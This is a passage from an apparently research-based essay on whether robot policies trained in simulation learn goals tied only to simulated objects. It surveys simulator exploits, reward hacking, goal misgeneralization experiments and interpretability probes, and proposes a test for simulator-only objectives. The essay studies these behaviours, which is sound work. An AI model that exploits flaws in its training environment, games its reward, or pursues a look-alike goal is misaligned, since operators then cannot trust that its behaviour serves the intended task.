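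The bug there affected the quantity being scored. A controller that stops the aircraft gently behaves differently, even inside the simulator, from one that causes a low number to be stored, and selection favoured the second. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the "engine coordinate" reading of the robot arm, on which the arm's objective is about stored numbers. But it is evidence only of what the score favoured, because nothing in the account suggests that the controllers represented the stored number or anything else as a goal.

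### Exploits in current simulators

Modern simulators still have such flaws. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes training a robot in simulation for tasks that included moving a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, and some policies learned to push hard against it to help place the person. That much force would have tipped a physical chair over. After the engineers enlarged the chair's collision outline in the simulator, the robot no longer touched the physical chair.

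Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a robotic fish to swim to a target. Their simulator calculated thrust from the speed of the tail alone:

v = A · 2πf, with thrust proportional to v²,

where A is the size of the stroke and f is its frequency. A stroke one-fifth the size at five times the frequency therefore produces the same thrust. In water, thrust also depends on vortices, which the simulator left out. A policy with direct control of the motor settled on a small, fast flutter, outside the range of motion for which the researchers had checked the simulator.

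They then capped the frequency. The resulting policy made large, slow strokes, and with it the physical fish came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs. They never ran the fluttering policy on the fish, so nobody knows whether it would have failed. Both policies earned reward for getting closer to the target, and the artefact affected only the choice of stroke.

A policy will come to depend on a feature of its simulator if the feature is reliable and useful. *PolySim* (2025) argues that any policy trained in one simulator inherits that simulator's modelling assumptions, and proposes training in several simulators at once. This should keep the policy from relying on quirks of any one simulator, but not on quirks they all share.

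### Means and goals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) provides a formal way to separate a simulator's errors about physics from errors in the reward. Keep the reward fixed, and let J(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π can expect. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) in the physical world, but J(π′) > J(π) in the simulator.

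π′ could be a wheelchair policy that leans on the chair, and π could be a more careful policy. In reward hacking, by contrast, the physics stays the same and two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders.

The paper proves that, for any reasonably rich set of policies, some such reversal exists unless the policies rank the same in the simulator as in the world or all have the same value in the simulator. The reversals can be small, but ruling out large ones requires a very accurate simulator. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. To guarantee that no two policies are reversed by more than 1 in both the simulator and the world, the simulator's transition probabilities must then be within about 0.0001 of the true ones.

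A policy can therefore exploit an artefact without having an unusual goal. A policy selected for moving people safely into wheelchairs would push on the chair if pushing worked throughout its training. But the paper also proves that every case of exploitation can be redescribed as reward hacking, because the bad policy would score better in the physical world under some other reward function. Someone who sees a robot tip over a wheelchair cannot tell from that alone whether the policy relied on the chair staying in place or aimed to tip it.

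We can learn more from what the policy does once the artefact is gone. If an agent can no longer slide along walls but still makes its way to the target, sliding was a means of getting there. If it looks for walls to rub against instead, that is evidence that its goal concerned the artefact.

By contrast, *CriticHack* (2026) describes a failure caused by the reward. Researchers fine-tuned policies in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. On the physical robot, the starting policy opened the upper drawer instead in 22.5 per cent of trials. That rate was 37.5 per cent after training with a flawed visual reward and 17.5 per cent after training that rewarded actual completion. With 40 trials per policy, these differences could be chance, but a replicated study did find a clear difference between the two rewards. A robot that opens the wrong drawer cleanly still has the skill to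 open drawers on hardware. It may have been aiming for the middle drawer and misjudged the height, but the errors depended on what the researchers had rewarded, which inaccurate simulated physics would not explain.

A policy can even exploit a simulator's errors and still work well on a physical robot. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies inside a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. Some policies learned actions that made no physical sense but earned high reward because the network's predictions were wrong. These policies often still worked well on the physical robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the robot may never have encountered the situations in which the policies had learned such actions. With prolonged training, however, success on the robot could fall.

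### Incompetence and confinement

On hardware, a policy whose objective was confined to simulation would leave the wooden block alone even though it was able to pick the block up. The robots that hit walls or jittered in front of a lamp failed because they were incompetent. Their behaviour does not suggest that doing nothing would have satisfied their objectives.

A better test than watching the robot is to add the physics that caused the trouble to a simulator and run the policy there. An incompetent policy should fail again, while a policy whose objective is limited to the simulator should succeed if it has the skill, because it is still in a simulator.

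Kadian and colleagues effectively ran this test when they turned sliding off. The colour-camera agent's score fell from 0.80 to 0.64 in the simulator, and it scored 0.61 in the physical room. The loss of sliding can therefore explain almost all of the drop, and the move to hardware little of it. The agent that estimated depth did better in the room than in the simulator with sliding off, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its objective referred only to the simulator.

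Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, reports a less clear-cut failure. Singh trained neural networks to predict the motion of the four-legged ANYmal D and then trained walking policies inside them. When Singh moved the policies to a conventional physics simulator, every policy from a network trained from scratch either fell or stood still. Bad training is a more likely explanation than an objective that covered only the original training world. We would expect a policy with such an objective to stand still, but these policies received only body measurements and walking commands, and many similar ones fell over. The failures also cannot be due to an objective that covers simulators in general, since the whole study took place in simulation.

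None of these studies describes a robot that ignored physical objects despite being demonstrably able to do its task on hardware. This is some evidence against the idea that training often produces objectives that refer only to things in the simulator. The evidence would be stronger if engineers had looked for such robots, or if most failures had been published.

### Why the record favours success

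When a policy fails to transfer, engineers usually make a change, such as capping a frequency or enlarging a wheelchair's outline, then retrain and repeat until the robot works. The final demonstration therefore shows the policy that worked after earlier versions failed. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, says that fitting even one simulator to a robot can take extensive engineering effort, and that the results may not carry over to another simulator.

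Suppose that three training runs in ten produced an arm that pursued only simulated blocks and stopped on hardware. The engineers would see an idle arm, suspect a bug, change something and train another policy, until they had a working arm to report. Their report could look identical to one from a project where training never produced a simulator-only objective. The success would still be evidence about the policy that succeeded, but very weak evidence about how often training produces goals that carry over to the physical world.

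In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents design small robots to cross obstacles, and they built every design that passed in simulation. Their first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the physical course in 44 tries, because tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of mesh. After an agent corrected the simulator using measurements and videos, 73 per cent of the passing designs for the two easier levels worked. The figure rose to 93 per cent after the agents also redesigned the robots that failed. A paper that reported only this last stage would leave out the 15 failures. These robots ran fixed motor programs, so their failures are evidence about how success is reported, not about learned objectives.

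Most teams do not publish the full count. Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 said how many trials a reported success rate was based on. *Physical AI* warns that "trials used to select a policy cannot certify it", since a policy chosen for doing well in a few trials may have been partly lucky. New trials would correct for that luck but would not recover the policies the engineers had discarded.

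Reported failures are also a selected sample. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually treat exploits as obstacles, fix the bug and never publish the story. They chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, partly for entertainment, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common exploits are. It is also likely to leave out robots that do nothing, which are the most important failures for the inference from transfer. Such a failure is easily mistaken for a hardware fault, such as a loose cable, and is less entertaining than a swimmer powered by errors in the simulated physics.

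## Experiments that separate the intended goal from look-alikes

Researchers can find out which of two goals a policy has learned by training it where both goals require the same actions and then testing it where they require different ones. Studies of robot transfer rarely include the second step. The clearest examples of experiments with both steps come from simulated mazes and video games.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which environments can separate the intended goal from a look-alike. A level is one layout of an environment. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the look-alike goal is also best for the intended one, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the look-alike goal earns clearly less of the intended reward than it could have. Training only on non-distinguishing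 levels can never penalize the look-alike goal, however long it lasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit, that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

### A coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. The agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and became good at the game. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

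Both "move right" and "go to the wall" explain this behaviour. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Training had also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the two networks, though trained together on the same episodes, had learned to rely on different features, neither of which was the coin.

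In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to earn a reward. In the test levels the ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

An agent can often succeed without pursuing the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The agent's small advantage probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

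### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why training on a very small share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a look-alike may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that pursues the look-alike everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may stop with this policy. In two of their simulated maze tasks, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. In the third task, the threshold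 was about 1 per cent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by choosing training levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the current policy earns there. A policy that pursues the look-alike goal has high regret in exactly the levels that expose it, so training keeps returning to them. They prove that a policy with nearly the lowest achievable worst-case regret cannot fail in this way on any mix of the levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1 per cent of the training levels distinguished the two goals. The methods were less dependable in a version of the keys game, where one did worse than plain randomization because it estimated regret badly.

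This remedy works only if training can reach at least one level that distinguishes the intended goal from the look-alike. No simulator can generate a level that distinguishes "block" from "block in a simulator", so searching for high-regret levels will not find one.

Armstrong and colleagues had an agent collect images from 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward, and use them to form two hypotheses about what the earlier reward had been for. A person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the coin. After further training on the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to build on. But a similar method could in principle use unrewarded images of a physical table to detect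 that "block" has two possible meanings, and an engineer could then choose which one to keep.

### "Yellow" in three colour channels

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests they had learned to seek yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the experiment. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original test favored the gem. After they fixed this, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

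The explanation seems to be that the network receives colour as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object shows up in both red and green. An agent can find the object using either channel. One that relies on the green channel will also go for a green line, and its designers might wrongly conclude that its goal is to reach lines. With plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sequence of mazes. The choice of channel was only part of the explanation, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

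### Choices between 276 pairs

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses the separating test in a systematic survey. Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They trained one agent on each of the twelve possible objects, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more. They also trained agents with an unrewarded second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

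For the test, the researchers added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent spent 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. No agent had been rewarded for choosing sensibly between two unfamiliar objects, so the choices might have been erratic.

They were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

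1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

A 400-point lead for object A over object B means the agent chooses A about 91 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs with 89.73 per cent accuracy, excluding near-ties. In other words, if an agent usually chose A over B and B over C, it usually chose A over C.

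On average, shape guided choices more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The balance between shape and colour also depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things.

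Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it never valued crosses as much as an agent trained only on the red cross.

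### Predicting a goal from its training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them.

Each object has a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

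v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The simulated agent reaches a lone object with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training raises

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The second term rewards some randomness, so the simulated agent never becomes perfect. Without a second object in the maze, the direction in which w changes is

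∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The change stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives v ≈ 1.43 and p ≈ 0.81. By then w has moved to

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the value that the goal still lacks. If earlier training has already given the goal's colour a high value, the numerator is small, so w changes little and the new shape gains less value.

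We can use the published values of S to calculate the values of the red cross and red diamond. The table below assumes that w starts at zero and that each stage runs until w stops changing, which slightly simplifies the fitted model. Values are scaled so that the latest goal is worth 1, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values.

| Feature | Trained on red cross | Trained on red diamond | Red diamond, then red cross |
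|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.67 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Diamond | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Training on the red cross alone makes the shape twice as important as the colour. If the agent has first been trained on the red diamond, the same training leaves the colour three times as important as the shape. In the last column, the old red diamond is worth 1.17 and the current goal 1, so this simplified calculation predicts that the agent would still choose the diamond if both were available.

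Brown and Young measured how far the full model's predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Prediction method | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
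| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model picked the more popular object in 87.7 per cent of clear-cut cases. That fell to 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. No method that adds up separate values for colour and shape could have an error below 0.125 on all the agents, so the model's error of 0.151 is good for one with 57 fitted parameters. Training history clearly matters, since using only the last stage does much worse, but the order of the stages matters less than the individual cases suggest.

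The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per training history. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, some of the agents might well have turned out differently with a different seed.

### Which feature the objective picks out

These experiments give some support to the inference from transfer. Brown and Young's agents chose consistently among objects they had never seen, including green ones, so what they had learned applied, as the inference requires, to features that different objects can share rather than to one particular object or place.

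But the inference also relies on choosing "block" as the feature because it is the simplest candidate left. The maze agents show that this step is unreliable. Their designers would have described the target as "red cross" or "yellow line", while the agents' choices followed a shape, a colour or one channel of an image, depending on the object, the seed and earlier training. A robot arm that reaches for wooden blocks might likewise be reaching for anything with straight edges. The maze experiments also do not rule out the camera-pattern reading, because the agents received only images, and a cross in those mazes was only a pattern of pixels.

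### Robots with two things to go for

Some robot studies now use the same design. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a general-purpose model called π₀ on a physical arm. In the training data, one camera position always went with one instruction, and a second position with another. When they combined the first camera position with the second instruction, the arm carried out the first instruction, because the model had learned to take its task from the camera position.

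Xing and colleagues score from 0 to 1 how strongly such a cue indicates the task. If two sets of training data have no tasks and no camera positions in common, the score is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within each set, summed over both sets and measured in bits. With no variety, the score is 1. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common camera positions in each set, C is 12 and the score is 0.25. The same reasoning should apply when a team mixes simulated and physical data. If the two sets cover different tasks, a policy can learn to use the simulated look of a scene as a cue to the task, and it will then have a simulation marker that it uses.

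In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another in a simulator. Five of the six models they tested almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. The sixth, π₀.₅, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a similar failure in which the requested bottle of salad dressing was missing and the arm still grasped at its usual spot.

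π₀.₅ was locating the moved object while also being pulled towards its old place, so it is too simple to say that the model had learned to go to a place. Zhang and colleagues found this by blocking, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction affects the arm's movements. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route that passes through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In a larger test, strengthening the influence that locates the object and weakening the pull towards the old place raised the rate from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, with no retraining. A test that separates the intended goal from a look-alike therefore shows which influence is stronger in a given situation, but the policy may have no single objective.

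Two experiments come close to separating an object from its appearance. In one, reported in *PointVLA* (2025), researchers replaced a bottle of laundry detergent with a picture of it on a screen. Robot models that used only flat images tried to grasp the picture, one of them repeatedly. A model that also received three-dimensional data did not reach for it. The models may have differed in whether they pursued an image or an object, but a policy whose goal was to grasp a solid bottle would also have reached for the picture if it had only a flat image to judge by.

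In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a panel hides blocks and cups from the robot's main camera, which shows them only in a mirror. A model called Astra had to cover three blocks with cups and then uncover them in a set order. It succeeded in one run, so it can act on objects that its main camera shows only as reflections. In another run, the instructions added that the visible objects were virtual images in the mirror, and Astra moved some cups but did not finish. Two runs are too few to say whether the extra information caused the failure.

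### A test for "block in a simulator"

Both experiments use a real object and an image of it. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test with a physical block and a simulated one. Such a test could build on the button suggested earlier.

1. Train the policy in simulation with two workspaces, each containing a block, and a button that switches its camera and controls from one to the other. Reward it for reaching either block, so that it learns what the button does.
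2. Check that the policy's network carries information about whether an image is simulated. If it does not, the test cannot reveal a simulator-only objective.
3. Replace one workspace with a physical table. Vary which workspace the arm starts in and how far away each block is, and record when it presses the button.
4. Repeat the test with an unfamiliar simulator in place of the table, chosen to look about as different from the training images as the table does.

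The last step is necessary because an arm might return to the original simulator simply because the images there are familiar.

| Learned objective | Original simulator or physical table | Original simulator or unfamiliar simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a block | Takes the nearer block | Takes the nearer block |
| Reach a block in a simulator | Goes to the simulator | Takes the nearer block |
| Reach a familiar-looking block | Goes to the original simulator | Goes to the original simulator |

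The researchers would also need a policy deliberately trained to want only simulated blocks, using some physical practice where wooden blocks earned no reward. If that policy did not press the button to return to the simulator, the other policies' failure to press it would mean little.

A study would need many policies to detect a rare simulator-only objective. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their random seed and found some whose preferences no other agent shared. If one training run in 500 produced a simulator-only objective, a study of twelve policies would have about a 2 per cent chance of including one. It would need about 1,500 policies for a 95 per cent chance. That is a lot of training, but Träuble and colleagues trained far more policies than that for their robot finger.

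## Evidence from inside trained networks

The two-workspace test can reveal a simulator-only objective only if the arm's network carries information about whether an image is simulated. Researchers can look for that information in the network. They can also alter it and see whether the arm's behaviour changes, which comes closer to showing what an objective depends on.

### Reading a network and changing it

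A running network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the situation from these activations, without changing the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, the simplest kind. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score,

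lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a probe used the network's activations to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. A probe might be able to compute this from a description of the board alone, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw observation. Those performed far worse, so the network had evidently computed part of the answer.

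A network can contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a probe might recover the colour of a table from the activations of a network controlling a robot arm, even though the colour has no influence on how the arm moves. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether information affects behaviour. In activation patching, they record activations in one situation, paste them into the same network in another, and observe what the system does.

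Bush and colleagues found that they could steer their agent by altering its internal plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) shows why such interventions are necessary. Most of the study's probes predicted well, but only the probe for box directions strongly affected the agent's moves when the researchers used it to edit the network.

### Codes for cube size and slippery ground

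Akkaya and colleagues probed the memory of the policies that turned a block and a Rubik's Cube. Each probe predicted whether some property of the simulated environment, such as the cube's size or the strength of gravity, was above or below average. At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than chance. Within seconds, accuracy for cube size rose above 80 per cent, while accuracy for the cube's mass stayed between 50 and 60 per cent. Akkaya and colleagues think the policies store what the task requires. The block-turning policy, which tosses the block around, held more information about mass in its memory than the Rubik's Cube policy did.

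A probe also predicted which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size. Guessing leaves 3 bits of uncertainty, while the probe's uncertainty levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to narrowing eight ranges down to four. Policies trained with more randomization held more of this information. Across four block-turning policies, from least to most randomized, probe accuracy for cube size was 68, 75, 79 and 83 per cent. This supports the view that randomized training can teach a policy to identify its environment instead of ignoring it.

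To see whether the memory mattered, the researchers wiped it partway through simulated trials. The next flip of the cube took longer, and then the policy sped up again. Wiping the memory erases everything in it, so the slowdown doesn't show that the policy used the stored information about cube size in particular to control the fingers. The probes also ran only on simulated episodes, and none tested for a difference between simulation and hardware. The policy had trained only in simulation, so it had no examples to learn that difference from.

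In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called A1 to walk in simulation. They designed the policy to base its actions partly on a code describing the environment. During training, this code consisted of eight numbers that a second network had compressed from 17 facts: the mass of the load and its position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A physical robot has no direct access to these facts, so a third network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement.

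| What the walking policy had to go on, in simulated tests | Success |
|---|---|
| True values of the eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Estimates of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Estimates of the 17 facts themselves | 56.5% |
| No adaptation | 52.1% |

The physical robot crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic over its feet, in 90 per cent of runs. In a run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, two of the eight numbers in the robot's code shifted when it began to slip, and they stayed shifted after it recovered its gait. The robot was using a code learned entirely from simulated surfaces to handle a physical one.

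Here the policy treats the physical world as one more setting of the simulator. The code summarizes how the robot should adjust its movements, and none of the 17 facts it is based on concerns whether the ground is simulated. Even if the policy's objective referred only to the simulator, nothing in the design would have made the policy stop pursuing it on hardware, so the robot's success there is little evidence against such an objective.

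### Policies that can tell simulation from hardware

A policy is more likely to learn the difference between simulation and reality if it trains on data from both. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained policies to imitate demonstrations of an arm pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. People steered the physical arm in the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. With 50 real demonstrations alone, the policy succeeded in 10 of 20 physical trials. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the best result to 19. With 10 real demonstrations, successes rose from 2 to 14.

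Wei and colleagues then trained probes on four of these policies to tell simulated inputs from real ones. They probed the features each policy extracts from its observations and the final activations before it outputs a movement.

| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Share of training samples from real data | Accuracy, observation features | Accuracy, final activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
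| 50 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 93% |

Perfect accuracy on the observation features is unsurprising, because rendered images look different from photographs. The last column is more interesting because a network can discard information it doesn't need, yet these policies kept the distinction nearly all the way to the action. Their behaviour differed too. In one run on the physical arm, most of the policy's movements were closest to real demonstrations, although its training set contained ten times as many simulated ones.

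Wei and colleagues tested whether distinguishing simulation from the physical world helps a policy by replacing the physical world with a second simulator, whose physics and appearance they could control. When the two simulators had different physics, making them look the same lowered the success rate, and giving the policy an explicit label for its environment restored it. When the physics matched, making the simulators look the same raised the success rate. Telling the two environments apart is therefore useful when they require different movements.

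Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found that probes could distinguish simulated from real data almost perfectly in every setting they tried, even where plots of the two sets of features seemed to overlap. Their best method gives the policy a label for its environment and trains the rest of its features to be as similar as possible across simulation and reality. With the best mix of data for each of three tasks, this method succeeded in 63 of 90 physical trials, compared with 46 for ordinary training on both kinds of data.

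The method also allows a rough test of what the label does, because the software can blend a prediction that uses the label with one that does not as the policy generates a movement. The policy succeeded in 56 of 90 trials with the label at full strength and in 63 with an equal blend. The difference could be chance, but the arm clearly remained competent. If the label had activated the objective, weakening it would probably have lowered the success rate. The result fits better with a label that adjusts how the arm moves, though giving the policy the wrong label would have been a stronger test.

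These policies have and use a simulation marker, which a simulator-only objective would need. Training could therefore produce a goal that depends on being in a simulator. This doesn't show that it did, and here the real demonstrations would have made such a goal less likely.

The restricted goal is a greater risk when a network has learned from other data to recognize simulations and is then trained on a task only in simulators, as the bowl-fetching humanoid may have been.

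### Locating a goal and moving it

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been in the top right-hand part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right-hand corner. A formula based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork where the two routes separated, correctly predicted which one the agent reached in 82.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent.

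So this network had learned to pursue different goals in different conditions, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This makes it somewhat more plausible that a network could learn a goal that applies only in a simulator.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven that marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

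The edits gave only partial control of the agent. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any edit did, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. In a second comparison, across every open square in 30 mazes, patches from mazes with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26 per cent on average. Patches from mazes with the cheese in the same place still changed them by 0.88 per cent, so the eleven channels carry information about more than the cheese's position.

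The edits changed where the network located its target but did not establish what counted as a target. Removing the activity that the cheese produced often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. An agent that pursued "cheese" and one that pursued "cheese in a simulator" would both have gone wherever the edited channels placed the cheese.

In larger models, researchers have often been able to decode a goal without being able to change it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports probes of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to navigate a grid described in text. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate location of the goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 per cent on average would have been right on the recovered map. But in preliminary experiments, patching a single layer at the kind of token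 position where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. Patching had an effect only when applied to all layers at once and at certain other token positions.

*STAGE* (2026) describes a similar gap in OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Researchers could tell from its activations which object was the target. They took 100 pairs of examples with different targets and pasted the activations for one target into the run for the other. This moved the arm's action closer to the correct action for the new target in only 37 per cent of cases. On average, the arm's action ended up slightly farther from the correct one than before.

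Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had much more success with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a language model that writes code. They traced the model's next step in a multi-part programming task, such as checking a list for palindromes, to 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text. When they copied the heads' output from a run on a Python program into a run on a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96 per cent of the time.

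This resembles the inference from transfer about "block", because the same goal worked in two environments that required different actions. But Sen Sharma and colleagues had selected the heads for their ability to carry an operation from one language to another. That search favoured components that leave the language out, so a condition such as "in Python" could have been elsewhere in the network. The goal also came from the prompt, not from training. When the researchers made a wider set of 250 heads read a different list of tasks, the model switched to the next step on that list about 94 per cent of the time.

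### What an internal test would have to change

Testing whether the objective refers to a "block in a simulator" would require changing the network's representation of which world it is in while leaving its representation of the block alone, which none of these studies did. Suppose that, after transfer, a robot arm reaches for a wooden block, and researchers have found a representation of "simulated" or "physical" that affects the arm's behaviour. If the representation is set to "physical" while the arm reaches, that is good evidence against a simulator-only objective. If it is set to "simulated", the successful transfer shows little, and the researchers should change it to "physical" and see whether the arm stops.

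Changing one code at a time can miss a condition like "block in a simulator", which is an interaction because it requires two facts to hold at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching single sites cannot detect certain interactions between them. In 171 of 185 runs on language models, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both sites together.

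Imagine starting with an empty physical table and pasting in the code for "block", the code for "simulated", or both. Let f be 1 if the arm reaches and 0 if it does not, and calculate

f(both) − f(block only) − f(simulated only) + f(neither).

If the objective is "block", the result is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. If it is "block in a simulator", the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the second case, neither code has any effect alone, so a researcher who tested them separately might conclude that neither matters.

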